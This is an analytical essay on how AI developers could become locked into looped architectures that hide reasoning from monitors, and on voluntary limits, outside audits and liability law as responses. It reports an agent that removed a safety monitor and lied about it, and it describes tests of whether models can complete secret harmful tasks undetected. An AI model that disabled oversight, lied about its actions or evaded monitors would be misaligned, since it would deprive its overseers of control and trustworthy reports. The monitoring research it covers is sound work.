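The best-known study of lock-in to a design with safety implications is Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and Britain opened a large gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956.

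Cowan, an economist, traces the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, had one that used pressurised water. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had so much trouble with it that it replaced it with a water-cooled one. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, adapted a design intended for an aircraft carrier. When electricity companies began to want reactors, light water already had years of military-funded development, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready to compete.

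General Electric and Westinghouse then sold 14 "turnkey" plants, promising to deliver them ready to run at a fixed price, and lost heavily on them. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the low prices and hopes of savings from larger plants led many electricity companies to underestimate what a reactor would cost, and they ordered more plants without a fixed price. Reliable figures for the cost of building and running the earliest plants arrived only after companies had ordered most of the plants that exist today, so competition had little chance to sort good designs from bad ones.

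Other countries followed. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and built pressurised-water reactors, which let it draw on the experience others already had.

The fuel in a light-water reactor keeps producing heat after the reaction stops and can melt if the cooling fails, as some of it did at Three Mile Island. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer type even after severe accidents. According to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, electricity company executives asked for safer and simpler reactors and accepted that extra safety margins would raise construction costs. They were open to improving the dominant design but rejected every radical departure from proven technology.

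Cowan's claim that light water reactors are inferior is harder to establish than his account of how they came to dominate. He reports that people consider them inferior, but nobody can know how the alternatives would have performed with the same money and experience. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its second generation of reactors ran far over schedule. Construction of Dungeness B began in 1965, and the plant first produced electricity in 1983. Lock-in was also incomplete, because Canada built a successful series of heavy water reactors.

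The decisive event in Arthur's model is random, but the Navy had good reasons for choosing its reactor design. Those reasons applied to submarines, and electricity companies ended up with the design before they could compare costs. Something similar could happen if developers settled on an AI design because it suited their training budgets, and hospitals and power companies then had no other modern option.

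### A flaw that surfaced after everyone had adopted the design

The entire processor industry, for example, adopted a design with a fault that almost nobody had noticed. A modern processor guesses which instruction comes next, carries it out before the guess is confirmed, and throws the result away if the guess was wrong. This technique, speculative execution, makes computers much faster, and from the mid-1990s it spread to nearly all of them.

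In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited speculative execution. Work that the processor discards leaves traces in its fast memory, which an attacker can use to work out passwords and other secrets. Manufacturers issued patches, some of which slowed computers down, and made partial changes to later chips. They kept speculative execution because a processor without it would have been far too slow to sell.

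The faster chip design would have won with or without an early lead. The harm was hard to undo because two decades of hardware and software had come to depend on its speed. AI developers are better informed than the chip makers were, because researchers are already warning about unreadable reasoning while looped models are still new.

### Whether markets really get stuck

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of the idea that markets get stuck with bad technologies. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three things people mean when they say history determined an outcome. An early choice may persist without doing any harm. It may turn out to be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct at a reasonable cost. Only the last kind shows that the market failed, and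 they argue that nobody has demonstrated a case of it.

Their reason is that an avoidable mistake is an opportunity for profit. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which design A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each additional user, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Left alone, every buyer picks A, but 100 users would get a total of about 1,900 from B and 1,500 from A.

Someone who owned B, perhaps through a patent, could therefore pay the early users to choose it. The first would need 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to the twentieth, for a total of 63. After that, B is worth as much as A without a subsidy, and the owner can recover the money from later users. The owner of A could also offer subsidies, but has less to gain and so can afford less. The market can still settle on A if nobody knows that B is better, but then nobody could have foreseen the mistake. A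 mistake would be avoidable only if someone knew, or could find out, that B was better but failed to profit from it, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider unlikely.

They test this on video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, so in Arthur's model it should have won. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with a larger cassette that held more tape, so its machines could record for four hours against Betamax's two. This suited buyers better because they wanted to record films and football games, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months despite Betamax's early lead. Many people instead believe that Betamax was the better product and lost through bad luck.

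They also re-examined the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of a bad design that survived because everyone had learned it. In the studies they trust, the rival Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of at most 2 to 6%, too little to justify retraining typists.

Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve poor foresight. A market can settle on a design before anyone knows how the alternatives would have turned out, as electricity companies did with reactors. The outcome isn't justified just because nobody could have profited from knowledge that didn't exist yet. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed one part of the argument about QWERTY, which is that typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on that keyboard first.

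For AI, the more serious gap in their reply concerns who benefits from the better design. The owner of B can recover the 63 because later users will pay for a better product. If B were better only because it spared strangers some harm, no later user would pay extra for it, so nobody would have a reason to subsidise the first twenty. Liebowitz and Margolis do count benefits to society in their definition of a mistake, but the remedy they rely on is profit. Their argument gives good reason to expect AI customers to escape a design that serves them badly, but much less reason to expect a market to escape one that serves customers well and endangers other people.

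### Chips and software that favour the incumbent

In Arthur's model, each new user makes a design more attractive to the next. With AI architectures, this effect applies mainly to developers, who benefit from shared chips, software, published methods and engineers who know the standard techniques. A hospital that buys access to an AI model gains little when other hospitals use models with the same architecture, and it may not know what that architecture is.

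In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas that don't fit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to present-day AI. Chip makers now optimise for transformers, which could hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over many rounds.

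The hardware lottery does not protect the readable design from competition with recurrent depth. A looped transformer does the same kinds of calculation as an ordinary one, on the same chips, and Gao and colleagues found that it used those chips more efficiently. For now, hardware is a greater obstacle to the most worrying designs, which would leave even less of their reasoning in writing. Those that carry an internal state from each token to the next, for example, are slow to train on current chips. That could change if a chip maker found it worthwhile to support them.

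Safer designs face the same obstacle. The proposal is to train models that stop partway through their layers, so that more of their reasoning has to appear as text. This is awkward for chips that process many passages in step, because part of the chip may sit idle if some tokens finish after 20 layers and others after 60. A safer architecture could therefore look more expensive than it needs to be, only because no one has built for it.

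*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, in reply to Hooker, that hardware and algorithms influence each other. Researchers can write algorithms and software for chips that are not yet common, and so create customers for them. This is easier for a company that designs its own chips than for a university group, so the developers with the most to gain from a cheaper design are also the most able to get hardware that suits it.

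### Models last months, reactors last decades

An AI design can be phased out much faster than a reactor design because models are replaced more often. Suppose reactors run for 60 years and their ages are evenly spread. If every new plant used a different design, half the reactors in service would still be of the old type after 30 years. If developers replaced their models every six months, switching half of them to a new design would take three months. In March 2026, OpenAI's researchers were describing the reasoning of models including GPT-5.2, and by September the company was selling Astra.

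Under the share formula, a design loses share as fast as it gained it if its advantage becomes an equally large disadvantage. If a looped design held 90% of the market and then had a disadvantage of 0.3 a month, its share would fall to 50% in about seven months and to 10% in about fifteen. The developer of a looped model may not have to wait for a replacement, since it can reduce the number of loops if it accepts weaker results.

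But replacing a model doesn't necessarily replace its design. Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer, once the dominant browser, lost its users despite Microsoft's efforts to keep them, and the company issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's new browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, which had beaten Internet Explorer. A developer that retires a looped model will likewise build the next one with loops if they still give an advantage.

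Fast replacement also leaves little time to learn. Over several years, electricity companies ordered most of their reactors before they had real figures from the first ones. AI developers can do the same within weeks. Rivals released looped models soon after the report about Astra, long before anyone could know how often such models cause rare, serious accidents. If a fault takes two years to appear, the model that first had it will have been replaced long before then, and several generations of successors may have inherited it.

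Some models can't be withdrawn. Thinking Machines released the weights of its looped model Inkling 2 Mini, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it, with any number of loops, after the company has moved on to something else.

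## Limits that developers set for themselves and with each other

A limit on risky designs helps most if it is set early, because designs spread quickly and some models cannot be withdrawn once released. A developer can set a limit alone, in a published safety policy, or agree on one with its rivals. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its promise to stop even if its rivals did not, and by the end of the year leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to slow down together.

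### When a limit can hold

Askell and colleagues work out when a company should keep its side of such an arrangement. Suppose a developer earns *a* if it and its rival both take care, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the rival will take care with probability *p*, it should take care itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Five things therefore make restraint more likely:

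- The developer trusts its rival more (*p* is higher).
- Both gain more from joint restraint (*a* is higher).
- The developer loses less if it turns out to be holding back alone (*b* is higher).
- It gains less by cheating on a careful rival (*c* is lower).
- Both do worse if neither holds back (*d* is lower).

In the stag hunt described earlier, each developer had to be more than 75% sure that the other would hold back before it would do the same. Shifting any one of the four payoffs by $200 million a year in favour of holding back, for example by cutting what a developer loses when it holds back alone, would lower that figure to 50%.

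Askell and colleagues model competition between developers as a single-round game for simplicity, and they think this makes cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish cheating. Restraint is harder when competition is close, because a small betrayal can change who leads. It is also harder when agreements are vague, because neither side can tell whether the other has broken them.

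Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation works better with outside enforcement. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a similar programme, Responsible Care, which Askell and colleagues describe as less successful. They suggest that the nuclear institute does better because a government regulator can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

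By these tests, companies should find it fairly easy at present to keep to a limit on the number of loops. The measured savings from looping are modest, so a company gains little by cheating. A limit on how good the base models may become would be much harder to keep to, because the companies' business is selling better models.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Askell and colleagues cite this promise as an attempt to avoid a race to the bottom.

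Later policies allow developers to loosen their own limits in response to a rival's progress. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These terms may change, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was revising its rules.

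Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival releases a dangerous system, which outsiders can often observe. Anthropic's depends on the size of its own lead. In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time.

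The argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone loses customers and influence while less careful companies carry on. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy already made a related argument that if another developer had created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it, and so might lower its safeguards while acknowledging the danger and pressing the American government to act.

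That reasoning depends on one dangerous system being about as bad as two, so it does not work for accidents like those of 2026, which began separately at OpenAI and at Anthropic. The clauses can also keep every company from pausing. Suppose three companies each promise to pause at some dangerous level unless a rival is within six months of them. If all three are within a month of each other, none pauses, although each would have paused if the others had. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on Anthropic's change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

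A company also judges for itself whether it has reached its own thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

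Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier". But according to Mowshowitz, the company told investors in its stock market listing filing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Attempts to protect readable reasoning

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues came close to a cross-industry statement on architecture. Its authors included Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines endorsed it. By the end of 2026, Thinking Machines had released a looped model, and The Information had reported that Astra used loops.

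Neither company broke a promise. The paper says its views are those of individuals, not necessarily of their employers, and says only that developers "might consider" whether to proceed with new architectures. It suggests that developers explain such a decision in the system card, but OpenAI evidently did not do so for Astra, since Raschka found no official confirmation of the loop.

The authors avoided firmer language because they thought some ways of training a model's reasoning directly might make it much safer, even at some cost to monitorability, and a strict rule could have prohibited those methods. This concern is sensible for training methods, but it is a weaker reason to leave the choice of architecture open.

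The Frontier Model Forum's brief goes a little further, because it proposes norms on behalf of an industry body. It recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until other ways of looking inside a model give similar insight. Other considerations may override its recommendations, according to the brief, so a company that wants to use loops can argue that all else is not equal because the looped model is cheaper to train.

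The Forum also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning. It fears that public attention would push companies to train the reasoning to look respectable, making it a less faithful record of how the model works. If companies don't publish it, the public cannot check for itself whether the reasoning is readable and has to rely on the companies or outside assessors.

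Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the news about Astra, is a three-part plan intended to make checking possible without exposing trade secrets.

First, companies would report each model's opaque serial depth (the longest chain of unread computing steps). The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company could state each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Outsiders could then interpret the figure, which they can't do with Pachocki's comparison of Astra to GPT-4 because GPT-4's depth is unpublished.

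An outside organisation would verify the figures without needing to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the verifier might be enough. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before investing heavily in it.

Second, companies would test how well their models can hide things and let outside experts review the unedited results, perhaps every six months. In one kind of test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and see whether it can complete the harmful one without a monitor catching it. They start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade detection, in case it was deliberately doing badly on the test. The more often a model succeeds, the less monitorable it is.

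Third, each company would publish a policy that sets out which designs it considers risky, what evidence it would need to approve one, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into such designs.

Sharing this information does not itself limit any company. It helps by raising *p*, because a company that can see its rivals holding back has less reason to expect betrayal. Similar information also made restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Redwood Research acknowledges that agents passing internal states to each other could communicate in ways nobody can read while adding little to the measured depth. Companies would therefore have to describe those connections separately.

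### A shared limit on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. To calculate it, a developer runs a model over text it has not seen, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign. If the logarithms are natural, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%.

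OpenAI measures this on held-out parts of its own code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. The probabilities in the middle column follow from the scores.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
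| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further new capabilities, of unknown kind |

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. A company that reached the limit would stop there until it had met the milestone. The developers would then set the next limit.

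Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he worries that monitoring is unlikely to improve as quickly. His research links better prediction to less readable reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would slow the loss of readability that comes from better prediction, whichever architecture a company used. OpenAI already has trouble with agents that resist monitoring. The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that in October the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

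The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding, so Askell and colleagues' warning about vague agreements applies to it. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not define the milestone or say how it would be measured or who would verify it.

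Pachocki lists four weaknesses in the metric himself, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces.

Developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data, train on different mixtures of data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, so a minimum of 0.9 would stop only the first. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable figure for its MAI-2 model because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. The figure was 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as saying that this was a special case.

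Perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about. OpenAI matched abilities to scores only after the models had shown those abilities, and nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess at the score where models become dangerous.

The third weakness, which seems the most serious, is that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pre-training, such as learning to reason in writing. These improvements produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers held back by a perplexity limit would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

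Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. If even a perfect predictor would score 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, and so would going from 0.70 to 0.68. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger leaps in ability, so limits set at equal score intervals would permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

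Another problem is that a company close to a limit would want to score badly, whereas companies usually want to score well on benchmarks. It could, for example, leave most computer code out of pre-training, score badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. Whoever verified the scores would need to know what the company had trained on.

A shared limit also disadvantages the leader most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. This makes OpenAI's offer somewhat credible if OpenAI is ahead. But the same offer would suit a company that expected others to overtake it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which position OpenAI is in.

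### Measuring speed instead of quality

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to make up for, and he too points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

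Kaplan's main concern is that AI systems could improve themselves without human oversight. In September, Anthropic had already suggested measurements that relate to this more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

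OpenAI measures the finished base model, while Anthropic measures the process that produces it. A fast-moving company could stay within a perplexity limit for months while its AI systems took over more and more of the research, and Anthropic's figures would show this. But the share of research "led" by AI is a matter of judgement, so two companies could easily count it differently.

A limit on computing power might be easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company record all its computing work in a database, including how many chip hours each job used, who ran it and what it was for. Each company would then publish how much computing power went to capabilities research and how much to other purposes, such as serving customers. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown. With a slowdown,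 it takes 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

This comes close to the remedy implied by Gan's model, in which the danger depends on the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. It also limits the harm to companies, which could go on selling their existing models. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by labelling capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

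### What outside assessors can see

All these limits depend on outsiders being able to check them. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents.

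OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes their terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than METR had proposed; scope of a second assessment still to be agreed |
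| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as an evaluator's primary job.

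Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong in one respect, since OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mikita Balesni, joint first author of the 2025 position paper and later an OpenAI employee, wrote that in the week he left the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. He is one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other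 employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI says the four agreements carry out its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company can therefore meet its terms with much weaker checks than those Altman promised.

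Anthropic's experience with METR shows that the public may learn little even when an outside evaluator gets generous access. METR saw sensitive data and interviewed staff, and it published its main conclusion, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

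In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that a detailed account of what speeds up research would help other companies go faster. Any limit on AI research will face this problem, since the most convincing proof of how fast a company is moving may also show its rivals how to speed up. Depth figures like the ones Redwood Research wants reveal much less.

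### Whether competitors may agree at all

An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can be illegal. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from colluding against their customers, by fixing prices for example, and a shared limit on how capable a model may be resembles that in some ways. American courts have also been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

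Agreements about technology can also count as cartels. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement left the public worse off, whereas a safety limit on AI would aim to protect the public, so the case does not settle whether AI developers could lawfully agree on one. They would still want legal advice before signing anything.

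Askell and colleagues answer that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research, and they cite O'Keefe's work on forms of self-regulation that antitrust law would allow. This distinction works well for common safety tests and published depth figures but poorly for a perplexity limit, because base model quality is one of the main things developers compete on.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that laboratories could adopt individually, each committing to common limits. This is probably legally safer than a joint agreement, because rules against cartels mainly target agreements. But a company that has made no agreement with its rivals can drop its limit at any time, and its rivals know this.

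### Developers who stay outside

Some developers will not join a shared agreement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* doubts that developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap, and questions whether Anthropic would now that it has public shareholders. Thinking Machines and Z.ai both released looped models within weeks of Astra, and neither signed the White House Accord. Microsoft supported OpenAI's openness about perplexity and published its own score, but publishing a score is easier than promising to stop.

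An outsider matters less the further behind it is. Suppose the members stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, while an outsider at 0.82 improves by 0.08 a year. The outsider would take 18 months to reach the members' limit. The members could use that time to improve monitoring, so even a temporary limit would be useful. If the outsider were only two months behind, the members would probably give up the limit almost at once.

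An agreement between developers could include a competitor clause that releases members from a limit only when an outsider has actually passed it, and an independent body could judge whether that had happened. The clause would protect members from being left behind by outsiders, but would not excuse a member from the limit because its lead over other members was small.

Developers that stay outside an agreement but publish their weights are, in one way, the easiest to check, because anyone can run Google DeepMind's public program on an open model and calculate an upper limit on its opaque serial depth without asking the developer. However, the result holds only for one loop count, which users can change.

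## What law can change: liability, disclosure and binding standards

A law can bind developers that would not join a voluntary agreement. Most laws that bear on a risky design change one term of the adoption rule. Under that rule, a developer adopts the design if its yearly gain, *G*, exceeds *λH*, where *H* is the added expected harm and *λ* is the share of it that the developer bears. In the earlier example, *G* is $200 million, *H* is $300 million and *λ* is 0.2. The developer bears only $60 million of the harm, so it adopts the design even though society is worse off.

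The table reruns the example under each kind of law, supposing that the law works as intended.

| Law | Term it changes | What the developer weighs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | gain of $200 million against $60 million | adopts |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion | *λ* rises to 1 | $200 million against $300 million | rejects |
| A tax equal to the harm that falls on others, $240 million | *G* falls below zero | a loss of $40 million, plus $60 million of its own harm | rejects |
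| A ban on the design | removes the option for everyone | nothing to weigh | cannot adopt |
| Compulsory disclosure | buyers and regulators can see *H* | depends on how they react | rejects if it loses more than $140 million of the gain |

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Making it easier to sue does nothing in this example, because the developer's $2 billion would cover only a fifth of the damage. Compulsory insurance avoids this problem because the developer pays every year, whether or not an accident happens. If insurers judge the risk correctly, the extra premium for the risky design is 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million, which makes the safer design cheaper.

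That works only if the premium depends on the design. If insurers cannot tell the two designs apart and charge every developer $150 million, switching to the risky design brings in $200 million without raising the premium. The insurer also bears the $60 million, so the developer has even less reason than before to refuse the risky design. To price the designs differently, insurers would need good evidence about how often unreadable models cause disasters, which nobody has. Their funds are also limited. If they can cover about $20 billion for one company, as Trout estimates, insurance alone raises *λ* to only 0.1 for a disaster costing $200 billion.

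Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, as a possible model for AI. Each operator of an American nuclear plant buys a first layer of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators pay into a common fund. The two layers together come to about $16 billion, and beyond that victims depend on Congress for compensation. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to object to a rival's reckless design. But it would also weaken each developer's own motive to be careful, because in a fund with five equal members, a developer would pay only a fifth of what its own accident takes from the pool.

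Existing American law offers victims several routes, none of them easy. To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the injury as a result. Product liability applies only if a court accepts that the AI system is a product. Keith's panel expected particular difficulty when a user deliberately told an agent to do wrong, or when several people had modified an open model. Tschider concludes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that very few legal options exist when a company creates an unsafe AI product. Contracts narrow these options further. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software companies still disclaim all liability in their terms of service, a practice that courts ended for physical products in the mid-20th century. However, these terms bind only customers, so they don't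 apply to a stranger whose servers an agent breaks into.

The European Union went further in 2024, when it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

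Those presumptions partly address the worry that a less readable design lowers *λ* by leaving less evidence. Suppose the opaque design halves the chance that victims can trace an accident to the developer, so that *λ* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A presumption against the developer could raise it back to 0.2 but no higher, because the company still owns only $2 billion. The directive also lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

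### Taxes and fines

A tax can work even if the developer could not pay for an accident, because the government collects it beforehand. Ideally it would equal the harm that falls on others, (1 − *λ*)*H*. At that level a developer would still adopt any design whose gain exceeded its total harm. But officials must estimate *H* to set the tax. If they thought the design added one percentage point of risk when it actually added three, they would set the tax at $80 million. The developer would keep $120 million of its gain, which is more than the $60 million it stands to lose, so it would adopt the design.

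Companies can now be fined for breaking specific duties, but not for choosing a risky design. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the limit is $300 million. If adopting the design meant breaking the Act, the fine would deter this developer only if it expected at least a 47% chance of the maximum fine every year. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall, which puts all of *G* at risk and is probably the stronger deterrent.

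### What Europe requires developers to report

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. All developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this documentation duty, and none of the duties described here forbids any particular architecture.

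The EU AI Act's Code of Practice describes one way to meet the Act's requirements. Developers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that some leading companies did not sign the Code. OpenAI did sign, and in July it set out how its safety work fits the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

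Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the Code turns the 2025 request by Korbak and colleagues, that developers report on monitorability, into a filing to the AI Office. That is broadly right. The text, which the institute reproduces as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Several of its provisions bear on recurrent depth:

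- The report describes the architecture in general terms and says how it differs from the developer's other models.
- It includes whatever the AI Office needs to judge whether the model materially changes the risks. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes models materially more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that people find harder to read.
- The developer updates the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because extra computing power at the time of use has changed what the model can do. Raising the number of loops could count, and the developer would then have to finish the update before customers got the changed model.
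- The developer keeps a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years and provides it on request.

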